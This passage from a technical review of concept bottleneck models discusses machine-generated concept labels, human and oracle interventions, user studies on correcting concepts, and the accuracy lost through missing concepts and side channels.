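A concept from this pipeline is a phrase that a language model associates with a class and that CLIP matches to some images. The pipeline does not ensure that the phrase describes something visible in a given photograph, or anything visible at all. The label-free model's list of bird concepts still contained "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" after filtering. LaBo's CIFAR-10 concepts for "horse" included a "large bed in the back for carrying cargo".

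The risk is greater in specialised fields. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the method to chest X-rays, using GPT-4o to supply the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images to do the scoring. It turns the scores into yes-or-no labels by splitting them into two clusters, which always produces a "yes" group, even when the scores don't reliably indicate whether the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves advise developers who have expert labels for a medical dataset to use those instead.

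### Finding the features first and naming them afterwards

A phrase from GPT-3 may describe something that CLIP cannot detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by first looking for features in CLIP's embeddings and then for words to describe them.

Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Given an embedding $a$ with $d$ numbers, it computes

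$$z=\max(0,\,W_E^{\top}a), \qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}z,$$

where $z$ has many more entries than $a$. Training minimises $\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term makes the sum reproduce the embedding, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so that only a few features are active on each image. No labels are necessary. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder once, on a large collection of web images, and reused its features for four other datasets.

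Each feature $j$ has a dictionary vector $w_j$, which is what it contributes to the reconstructed embedding. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, Rao and colleagues could compare this vector with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words. The feature takes the name of the closest word:

$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(w_j,\,E_T(v)\big).$$

A sparse linear classifier predicts the label from the named features. In one example, the features "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead the model to predict "ball pit". A feature named "asleep" was most active on sleeping animals of several species, in datasets the autoencoder had not been trained on.

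The construction guarantees that a feature is present in the embedding, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity cannot ensure that a person would recognise it as one thing. The naming rule also gives every feature the nearest word as its name, however distant that word is. Rao and colleagues asked people whether a feature's top images had something in common and whether the name fitted. The features were more coherent than CLIP's own units, but coherence fell as the distance to the nearest word grew. Developers could leave features unnamed when that distance is large.

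A vocabulary of common single words has no entry for "hooked seabird beak", so a feature for it would get a vaguer name. Developers also can't request a specific concept. If a radiologist needs "bone spur" and the autoencoder hasn't learned a feature for it, the bottleneck won't include that concept.

### Using free text as the bottleneck

Instead of producing a list of scores, one model can describe the image in words and a second model can classify the description. *Reading Is Believing*, a 2024 paper on these language bottlenecks, notes that researchers generally regard them as less accurate than standard classifiers because putting an image into words loses information. Captions from recent models have narrowed that gap.

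In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues prompt Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, to describe attributes such as colour, shape and texture in five captions per image, or three for ImageNet. A program then replaces every class name or broader category name with a neutral term such as "the object". They fine-tune RoBERTa, a text model, to predict the class from each caption, and average the scores over all captions of an image. The system identified 76.9% of the birds and 73.9% of the ImageNet photographs. On a flower dataset it reached 84.2%, well below the 94% to 99% of the image-based bottlenecks they list.

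This design extracts concepts last. For each correctly classified training image, the method proposes caption phrases that affect the classifier's output. It deletes each phrase in turn and records how much the true class's score falls, then groups similar phrases and ranks the groups by their total effect. A phrase such as "red crown" ranks at the top because the text classifier relies on it.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested whether people could use these phrases to correct the model. For each of three datasets, they took the test images from the 20 classes the model misclassified most often, added the true class's top-ranked phrase to every caption, and reran the same classifier.

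| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |

These gains are weak evidence about meaning. The test uses the correct answer to choose the phrase, and the ranking favours phrases that raise that class's score, so adding one should help almost by construction. Cagliyan and colleagues report no comparison with random phrases or phrases from a wrong class, and the procedure doesn't check whether the phrase is true of the photograph. A more informative test would have someone who doesn't know the species add a feature they can see.

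They also describe the design as free of leakage by construction. Giving the classifier only text does close one side channel, but a caption can include details that are not visible in the image. If Qwen3-VL recognises a red-headed woodpecker, it may list the species' typical features, including parts that are out of view, and censoring removes only the name. Their check on the meaning of the phrases does not address this, because GPT-3.5, which rated 92% of the phrases as fitting their class, was not given the image.

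*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the concept predictor and replaces the label predictor with a language model. The language model receives the names of the concepts that the image appears to have, a shortlist of classes from an ordinary label predictor, and some solved examples. When nobody has labelled the concepts, the names are CLIP's ten best matches for the image. With a concept predictor trained on human labels, the change raised accuracy on birds from 75.2% to 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of an end-to-end network.

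In this model, the language model receives the concepts' names, so their usual meanings affect the answer. In an ordinary bottleneck, a developer can swap the names of two concepts without changing any predictions, because $f$ receives only numbers. Users can also mention something that was never on the list. In one example, the model mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet and corrected itself after a user wrote that the bird had a forward-arching feather on its head. However, the language model also uses its own knowledge of birds, so the listed concepts may not fully explain an answer.

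### Comparing machine labels with human ones

Tests on a model's top images or top phrases don't measure how often its labels are right. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured this in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* They used three datasets with existing concept labels and gave the models the same list of concepts, so any disagreement came from the labelling, not the list. They had to leave out Discover-then-Name because it cannot take a list in advance.

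The datasets were Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects), CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and the bird dataset. Besides CLIP, Debole and colleagues tested Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a text description and supplies the labels for a bottleneck called VLG-CBM, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Each cell gives precision, the share of the model's positive labels that were correct, then recall, the share of actual positives that the model found.

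| Labeller | Shapes3D | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The poor results on Shapes3D are striking because "red" and "sphere" are such simple concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes are too unlike the images these models were trained on. For CLIP's row, they trained a small classifier for each concept on CLIP's embeddings instead of using raw similarity scores.

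LLaVA's result on birds probably overstates how well it labels images. Each prompt began by naming the species, so LLaVA could answer using information about that species from its training. This helps especially on this dataset, because the standard labels give every photograph of a species the same attributes. The models tested were also fairly small, partly to keep the cost down, and larger ones may label better.

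### Repairing the labels with a few human annotations

In the follow-up *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) asked how much a few human labels would help. CLIP may misjudge whether one photograph shows a grey belly and still place photographs of grey-bellied birds near each other. If so, labels for a few photographs can spread to their neighbours.

They spread the labels with Gaussian processes, which predict a concept for a new image from the labelled images whose embeddings are nearby. The influence of one embedding $z$ on another, $z'$, depends on the distance between them:

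$$K(z,z')=\alpha^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right).$$

At a distance of $\rho$, the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at $3\rho$ it is about 1%. The prediction becomes uncertain far from any labelled image, and the method uses this uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label next. Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340.

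The measure of concept accuracy is the F1 score. The table compares the result with the best of three machine-labelled bottlenecks (LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM) and with ordinary bottlenecks. The skin dataset contains photographs of lesions.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Best machine-labelled model | Ordinary model, 340 images | Gaussian processes with CLIP, 340 images | Ordinary model, all images |
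|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On Shapes3D, the label-free model's task F1 was 0.96, but its concept F1 was only 0.57. On birds, its task F1 of 0.67 nearly equalled the 0.69 of the ordinary model with all labels. Yet when it ranked photographs by how likely they were to show a concept, it did slightly worse than chance (0.45, where random ranking gives 0.5). Its concept scores helped $f$ identify the species, but they did not measure the concepts they were named after.

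The Gaussian processes also made the concept scores better calibrated. When scores are well calibrated, a concept with a predicted probability of 80% is present about 80% of the time. Their calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, against 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-labelled models. Ordinary bottlenecks trained on all the human labels still had errors of 0.32 to 0.41, so human labels alone were not enough for good calibration. Much of the improvement in accuracy may come from combining human labels with a good embedding, whichever method spreads the labels to unlabelled images. When Debole and colleagues used embeddings from DINO, an image model trained without captions, a simple linear classifier did about as well as the Gaussian processes on images of faces and skin.

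For the birds, labelling 340 photographs with 112 concepts each takes at most about 38,000 judgements, compared with roughly 540,000 for the whole training set. But the bird result is hard to interpret, because labels that are uniform within a species will spread well in any embedding that groups photographs by species, even if the embedding doesn't encode the attributes. The skin result is limited because its seven "concepts" are types of lesion and the task is to predict whether a lesion is malignant, so the bottleneck names a diagnosis without breaking it down into visible signs.

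Shapes3D and the face images are cleaner tests because each image has its own concept labels. On Shapes3D, 340 labelled images closed about four-fifths of the gap between the best machine-labelled model and the fully labelled one. On faces, they closed a little over half.

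## Does correcting a concept improve decisions?

An intervention overwrites some of the predicted concept scores and leaves the others alone. If $\hat c=g(x)$ is the list of predicted scores and the user supplies a value $v_j$ for each concept in a set $S$, the new answer is

$$\tilde y=f(\tilde c),\qquad \tilde c_j=\begin{cases}v_j & \text{if } j\in S\\ \hat c_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

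The crow model described earlier gave "crow" a probability of 75% from scores of 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "red belly". If a user sees that the wings are brown and sets the "black wings" score to 0, the sum becomes $2(0)-1(0.2)-0.5=-0.7$ and the probability falls to 33%. The "red belly" score stays at 0.2. The correction does not change $g$, so $g$ can make the same mistake on the next photograph.

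The rule for correcting logits sets a concept's logit to its 95th training percentile for "yes" and its 5th for "no". Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that this can move the logit in the wrong direction. If the 95th percentile is 4 and the model has already given "black wings" a logit of 6, confirming that the wings are black lowers the logit to 4.

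*Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the benefit of interventions as the resulting change in expected accuracy. If $t$ stands for whatever the user does to the scores after looking at the input, the benefit is

$$\Delta=\Pr\big[f(t(g(x),x))=y\big]-\Pr\big[f(g(x))=y\big].$$

In most published experiments, $t$ is an oracle, a program that looks up the true concept values in the dataset. These experiments measure what a model could gain from perfect corrections. A real user has to notice the wrong score and know the right value, and even then may not enter it.

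### Corrections from an oracle

Koh and colleagues used an oracle for both tasks. On the knee X-rays, it replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, in a fixed order chosen on held-out data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent bottleneck did slightly worse than the others with no corrections but best when the oracle had replaced all ten concepts. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which the oracle supplies. The joint model with $\lambda=0.01$, whose training favoured the label, was at the other extreme and did slightly worse with true values, as noted earlier. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was linear than when it was a three-layer network, although the two had similar accuracy beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Developers therefore can't infer from a model's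 task and concept accuracy how well it will respond to corrections.

In the bird experiment, each question to the oracle covered a group of concepts, such as every possible wing colour, and the oracle answered only about parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially only after questions about several groups, partly because the questions came in random order. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the experiment assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. Unlike an ordinary user, the oracle also reads its answers from the list of attributes for the correct species, so every answer is a clue to the label, even where it doesn't match the individual bird.

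Corrections can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the score of every concept that the labels marked as present, which increased accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. This fixed 61% of the errors (roughly 830 photographs) but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong (roughly 440). On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%, and under 3% of the correct predictions became wrong. As a control, the experiment raised the same number of wrong concepts for each image. Accuracy then fell to 53.5% on birds and 81.1% on ImageNet, so the gains depended on which concepts were raised.

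### Choosing which concept to ask about

Nobody will check 112 concepts for every photograph, so the order of the questions matters. Chauhan and colleagues score each unchecked concept $i$ and ask about the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i=\alpha\,H(\hat c_i)+\beta\,I_i-\gamma\,q_i.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the predicted concept, which is highest when the model gives it a probability of 50%. $I_i$ measures how far the answer is expected to move the probability of the currently predicted label, and $q_i$ is the cost of asking. The three terms are rescaled, and their weights are tuned on held-out data.

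The measure of influence, $I_i$, can be small even when one of the possible answers would overturn the prediction, because it is the gap between the current probability and the average probability after the answer. In the crow model, the wings are black with probability 0.9. Confirming that they are black would raise the probability of "crow" from 75% to 79%, and learning that they are not would lower it to 33%. The weighted average of these outcomes is 74%, so $I_i$ is only about 0.01. Even so, combining influence with uncertainty worked better on the birds than using either alone.

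The policy also did better than any fixed order on birds, knees and chest X-rays. Chauhan and colleagues report the gain from five questions as 5–10% in their abstract and as 20–25% over fixed orders in their results. For the chest X-rays, they consulted medical experts and assigned effort scores of 1, 3 and 10 to concepts that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to judge. When the policy took these scores into account, it was more accurate for the same total effort.

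An oracle supplied all the answers, which probably makes the policy look more effective than it would be with real users. For one photograph, the policy selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. An oracle with a list of the species' typical features can answer these questions, but a user looking at the same photograph may not be able to. The model is often uncertain about a concept because the image shows it poorly, which makes the concept hard for people to judge too. The policy should help more when the user has another source of information, such as the live bird or an examination of the patient.

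In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) use a distilled copy of the label predictor $f$ to decide the order in which the user checks concepts. They round the concept scores to yes or no and train a few shallow decision trees to reproduce $f$'s outputs. Each tree follows a path through at most three concepts and adds some amount to every class's score. If a path adds very different amounts to different classes, a mistake in one of its concepts could easily change the predicted class, so the user checks those concepts first.

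Before any corrections, the trees were less accurate than the original label predictor on birds (75.9% against 79.8%). With the user's corrections, they overtook it after three paths, or after only one on the version of the dataset with shuffled backgrounds. Part of this advantage comes from the trees' yes-or-no inputs, which a user can correct exactly, whereas the original predictor received logits set by the percentile rule.

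Shen and colleagues also tested the ranking on news articles and restaurant reviews, with three doctoral students supplying the correct concept values. One reviewer praised the food and service but wanted quieter music. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it had detected a concept called "Customer Expectations" that was not in the review. Of the rankings compared, only the one from the trees led to a correction that fixed the prediction. However, the test used only texts the model had got wrong, so it could not show how often a correction would make a correct prediction wrong.

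### Correcting related concepts together

In an ordinary bottleneck, telling the model that a bird is mainly yellow doesn't affect its score for a yellow crown. Vandenhirtz and colleagues make one correction update the related concepts. Their stochastic concept bottleneck model predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits, consisting of a mean $\mu_j$ for each concept and a covariance $\Sigma_{jk}$ for each pair. When a correction moves the logit of concept 1 from $\mu_1$ to $\eta_1$, the mean for concept 2 becomes

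$$\mu_2'=\mu_2+\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1-\mu_1).$$

If the ratio for "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" is 0.8, a correction that raises the first logit by 2 raises the second by 1.6. For example, the second logit might rise from −0.5 to 1.1, which increases the concept's probability from 38% to 75%. A badly chosen $\eta_1$ would now distort other concepts as well, so instead of using the percentile rule, Vandenhirtz and colleagues search within a 99% confidence region for the value that best fits the user's answer.

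On birds and on CIFAR-10, the first few corrections improved their model's accuracy more than they improved the alternatives', and their model was no less accurate without corrections. Corrections helped far more when the model's uncertainty determined which concepts to ask about than when the concepts were chosen at random. The method might do somewhat worse on other datasets. The bird labels are uniform within each species, so the attributes are more strongly correlated than in real birds. The CIFAR-10 labels came from CLIP, so corrections there only brought the scores closer to CLIP's labels.

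The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces it with a hidden category and treats concepts as independent within each category. Each answer changes the probabilities of the categories, which in turn change the probabilities of the other concepts.

The danger of spreading corrections is that wrong answers spread too. If a user mistakes a sunlit brown bird for a yellow one, the model also assigns a higher probability to a yellow crown. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave user error and uncertainty to future work.

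### When the expert errs or the data shift

In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a model to decide when to ask a person. Each concept predictor can output "present", "absent" or "ask", and the label predictor can also leave the final decision to the person. A wrong answer from either the model or the person carries a penalty of 1, and asking adds a penalty of $\lambda$ (distinct from the weight used in joint training). The best policy is to ask only when the person's chance of error plus $\lambda$ is below the model's chance of error. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the person errs 10% of the time on a concept, the model should ask if its own error rate is 20%, but not if it is 12%.

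For the birds, the researchers simulated fallible answers about concepts, based on how certain the original workers had been, and assumed that people always name the species correctly. When the penalty for consulting people was low, the model left nearly every species decision to them and therefore scored close to 100%. At higher penalties, a model that could consult people about concepts did no better than one that could not. Consulting them did help in individual cases. With answers about five of the 112 concepts, the model correctly classified a sparrow partly hidden by grass that it would otherwise have misclassified.

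This null result may underestimate people, because the "true" concepts were again the typical features of each species. A person who accurately described an unusual bird would have been counted as wrong.

Pugnana and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 images with class labels from real people. The 16 concepts were not enough to distinguish a cat from a deer. With no penalty per query, accuracy was 91.9% when only class queries were allowed, 90.7% when only concept queries were allowed, and 98.4% when both were allowed, though an oracle still answered the concept queries.

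Corrections should be especially valuable when images differ from the training data, for example when a scan is noisy but an expert can still read it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the most accurate concept-based models benefit much less from corrections on such images. These models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The vector also carries leakage, which is information about the image beyond the concept itself, and this helps when the list of concepts is incomplete. A correction replaces a concept's "absent" vector with its "present" one, but the network computes both from the image, so noise in the image still distorts the corrected vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning".

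An ordinary bottleneck that passes on probabilities doesn't have this problem, because a correction sets each probability to exactly 0 or 1. Once the oracle had corrected every concept, such models were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. But missing concepts reduced their accuracy more. With only a quarter of the bird concepts available and no corrections, an ordinary bottleneck identified 56.5% of the birds, compared with 74.4% for a model with vectors.

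To get the benefits of both designs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues split each vector into a fixed part $\bar c_i$ and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c_i=\bar c_i+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i(x).$$

The entropy $H(\hat p_i)$ of the predicted concept is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so the part that depends on the image shrinks when it is least reliable. This model matched ordinary vector models on clean images and gained much more from corrections on noisy ones. On the incomplete tasks, it did not always recover its clean-image accuracy. It still needs an expert who can recognise the concept in the degraded image.

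### How many concepts people can judge

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 online workers to look at photographs of scenes and mark which concepts on a list were present. The workers then guessed which of four classes a model had predicted, while an on-screen explanation showed a score for each class based on the concepts they had marked. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

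| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts present in the images, even when they had only eight to check. An oracle misses none, so its corrections are a poor stand-in for human ones. Participants' mistakes also affected their guesses about the model's prediction. The study used only images for which the explanation would point to that prediction if every concept were marked correctly. When asked how long they wanted explanations to be, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

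The study measured how well people read explanations, not how well they correct a model. Checking a few scores the model flags should be easier than filling in a whole list. Still, the study suggests that users can't be expected to review all 112 bird concepts or the thousands in some machine-written lists.

### Experiments with people making decisions

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct the concepts a bottleneck model predicted. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 other participants, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. The effect on accuracy was about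 the same whether or not people could change the concepts.

Seven of the 12 experts made corrections, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who could. Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis. Almost half of the 93 were intermediate values or repeated adjustments rather than clear corrections, which suggests that the experts were also exploring how the model responded. With so few experts and only 13 players per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

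Bogani and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with 705 participants and 6,959 decisions. In one study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The models used only six concepts, partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' results. The concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails, and "striped chest" and "white throat" for the birds.

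Each participant classified ten items without feedback. Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Always following the model would therefore give 80% accuracy. They randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of support.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
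| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts, which the user can change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. But the direct comparison between concepts and the label alone was not significant on birds either, so these results do not show that concepts are better than a label. Showing concepts helped most clearly on the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts but could not change them were right on 68% of these, against 55% for people who saw only the label.

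The last two rows differ only in whether people could correct the model. With corrections, accuracy was the same on emails and one percentage point higher on birds. Corrections by an oracle produced much larger gains, although there was less to gain here, with six concepts and a model that was already right on 80% of items.

People mostly corrected the right concepts. On birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On emails, where the concepts are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%. Most of the model's concept errors still went uncorrected. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on birds).

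Bird decisions were more accurate when participants had changed at least one concept than when they had not (88% against 79%), but there was no such difference on emails. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never intervened, accuracy on birds rose to 86%, just significantly above the label-only group ($p=0.049$). They acknowledge that those who chose to intervene may have been more motivated. The exclusion removes passive participants from only one group, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. They point out that the same exclusion made no difference on emails. This makes motivation a less likely explanation for the whole effect but doesn't rule it out, because extra effort may help more on unfamiliar birds than on familiar kinds of email.

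Corrections were also more likely to help in the bird study than they would often be in practice, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

Participants who had changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating was 3.5 on emails and 4 on birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group, though their overall trust in the model was not significantly lower. Some loss of confidence may be appropriate, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

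## How much accuracy does the bottleneck cost?

The models in Bogani and colleagues' experiments used six concepts, few enough for a person to check. But a short list may leave out something that determines the right answer. If the label predictor receives only the listed concepts, better training cannot make up for the omission.

Suppose that four bird species are equally common and that the only concept is "red crown", which two of them have. A label predictor that receives only a yes or a no cannot distinguish between the two species with red crowns or between the two without. It can do no better than name one species for "yes" and one for "no", so its accuracy is at most 50%. Adding "striped chest" raises this limit to 100% if exactly one species in each pair has a striped chest, because each species then has its own combination of answers. If both red-crowned species have striped chests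 and the other two don't, the new concept only repeats the old one and the limit stays at 50%.

For any list of concepts, the highest possible accuracy from the true concept values is

$$\sum_c \max_y P(c,y).$$

The predictor outputs the most common label $y$ for each combination of concept values $c$. In the one-concept example, its accuracy is $1/4+1/4=1/2$.

Information theory gives the same picture. Processing an input cannot add information about the label, and identifying one of four equally likely species takes two bits, while a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats a list of concepts as complete when

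$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0.$$

The left side is the information that the image $X$ still provides about the label $Y$ once the concept values $C$ are known. If a photograph always determines the species, the left side is one bit when "red crown" is the only concept and zero when both concepts are used.

The 50% limit applies to hard concepts, which the model rounds to yes or no. A model that uses soft scores can exceed it. If the model gives "red crown" a score of 0.95 for one species and 0.80 for the other, a user would read both as "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. Much of the disagreement about how much accuracy a bottleneck loses is about whether to count accuracy gained in this way.

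### Three sources of loss

Missing concepts are one reason for lower accuracy. A model with a complete list of concepts can still lose accuracy if the concept predictor predicts some concepts incorrectly or the label predictor is too simple to combine them correctly.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a task with missing concepts from the celebrity photographs in CelebA. It has 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such values have 64 possible combinations, so a label predictor that receives only these values can predict at most 64 of the classes. In the usual bird task, by contrast, the true attributes identify the species, so an independent bottleneck's errors come almost entirely from the concept predictor.

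Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give an example in which the label predictor limits accuracy. The label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor adds up weighted concept values and compares the sum with a threshold. If the sum is below the threshold when neither concept is present and above it when either is present alone, it is higher still when both are present, so the predictor answers "yes" when the label is "no". The predictor must get at least one of the four combinations wrong, which limits its accuracy to 75% if they are equally common.

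Developers who have concept labels can separate these losses with two substitutions. First they replace the predicted concepts with the true ones, which recovers the accuracy lost to concept errors. Then they train a more flexible label predictor on the true concepts, and any further gain is accuracy that was lost because the original predictor was too simple. The remaining gap to an end-to-end model is mostly due to missing concepts.

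Without such a test, it is hard to tell why a bottleneck model loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with machine-written concept lists are still less accurate than opaque networks, and infers that the lists lack information that the images contain. That may well be right, but these models also have noisy concept scores and sparse linear label predictors, and either could produce the same gap.

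### A vector for each concept

A concept embedding model is one of the vector-based models from the previous section. The network first computes features $h$ from the image. For each concept $i$, it then computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent":

$$c_i^+=a(W_i^+h+b_i^+),\qquad c_i^-=a(W_i^-h+b_i^-),$$

where $a$ is a simple non-linear function. A scoring layer, which all concepts share, turns the two vectors into a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present. The model mixes the vectors in that proportion:

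$$\hat p_i=\sigma\big(W_s[c_i^+,c_i^-]+b_s\big),\qquad \hat c_i=\hat p_i\,c_i^+ +(1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^-.$$

The label predictor receives all the mixed vectors, which total 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird concepts at 16 numbers per vector. Training minimises the label loss plus a weighted concept loss on the probabilities, as in a joint bottleneck. A user corrects a concept by setting $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also make random corrections during training so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

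The gain can be large when concepts are missing, as the earlier comparison on a quarter of the bird concepts showed.

However, both vectors depend on the whole image and can carry information unrelated to their concept. In the four-species example, the "present" vector for "red crown" could be (1, 0) for one red-crowned species and (0, 1) for the other. A single concept would then be enough for 100% accuracy, but the user would see "red crown: yes" for both species and could not tell why the model classified them differently.

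Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found signs of this in trained models. They deleted concepts from each model one after another, starting with the most influential, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over the deletions. On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts, the area was 0.06 for an ordinary soft bottleneck and 0.50 for a concept embedding model. The embedding model's remaining vectors evidently still contained much of what the label predictor needed.

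### Side channels and residual terms

Instead of enlarging the concepts, developers can leave them as they are and add a side channel. Debot and Marra show that many such designs have the same form. If $z$ is whatever the side channel computes from the image, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

Depending on the design, $z$ may be a few extra units, a vector, or a choice among logic rules. In the extreme case, $z$ encodes the label itself and the label predictor does not use the concepts. Even a linear label predictor would then explain nothing, because all its weight would be on an unnamed unit.

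To measure how much a model depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra replace $p(z\mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the prediction stays the same. With only two possible answers, many predictions would agree by chance, so a model with a middling score, such as 60%, can still depend strongly on its side channel.

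Debot and Marra tested several designs on CelebA and on MNIST-Addition, a task in which the input is two handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits' values and the label is their sum. The digits determine the sum, so no side channel is necessary. Models trained only for accuracy still relied on one, even when their label predictor was flexible enough to add the digits. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel, the flexible models became accurate without using it.

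Models with simpler, more readable label predictors were either very accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. One design that used logic rules also failed at first. After Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it was nearly perfect without its side channel, so a label predictor can be readable without being linear.

On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, the models had to predict whether a person was male, young and attractive from the remaining attributes, using features from a pretrained ResNet-18. The best model with a linear label predictor reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In predicting "young", the penalised model put much more weight on concepts such as "gray hair" and less on the side channel. This suggests that the unpenalised model used its side channel far more than it needed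 to. Removing the side channel could still lower accuracy by more than 0.2 points, because Debot and Marra chose the most accurate of the penalised models, which may still depend on the side channel for some images.

Removing such a channel completely can greatly reduce accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model scored 0.36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a text, with a residual term for whatever its concepts failed to capture, and 0.31 without that term. Guessing among the four endings gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

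The usual measures of leakage can also miss a side channel, because they use only the concept scores. In *Measuring What Matters*, one design had a leakage score of 0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless defends letting extra information through, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and people will not accept a large loss of accuracy. The defence depends on training the label predictor to use the concepts properly. Besides the usual losses, training includes the label loss after every concept has its true value:

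$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

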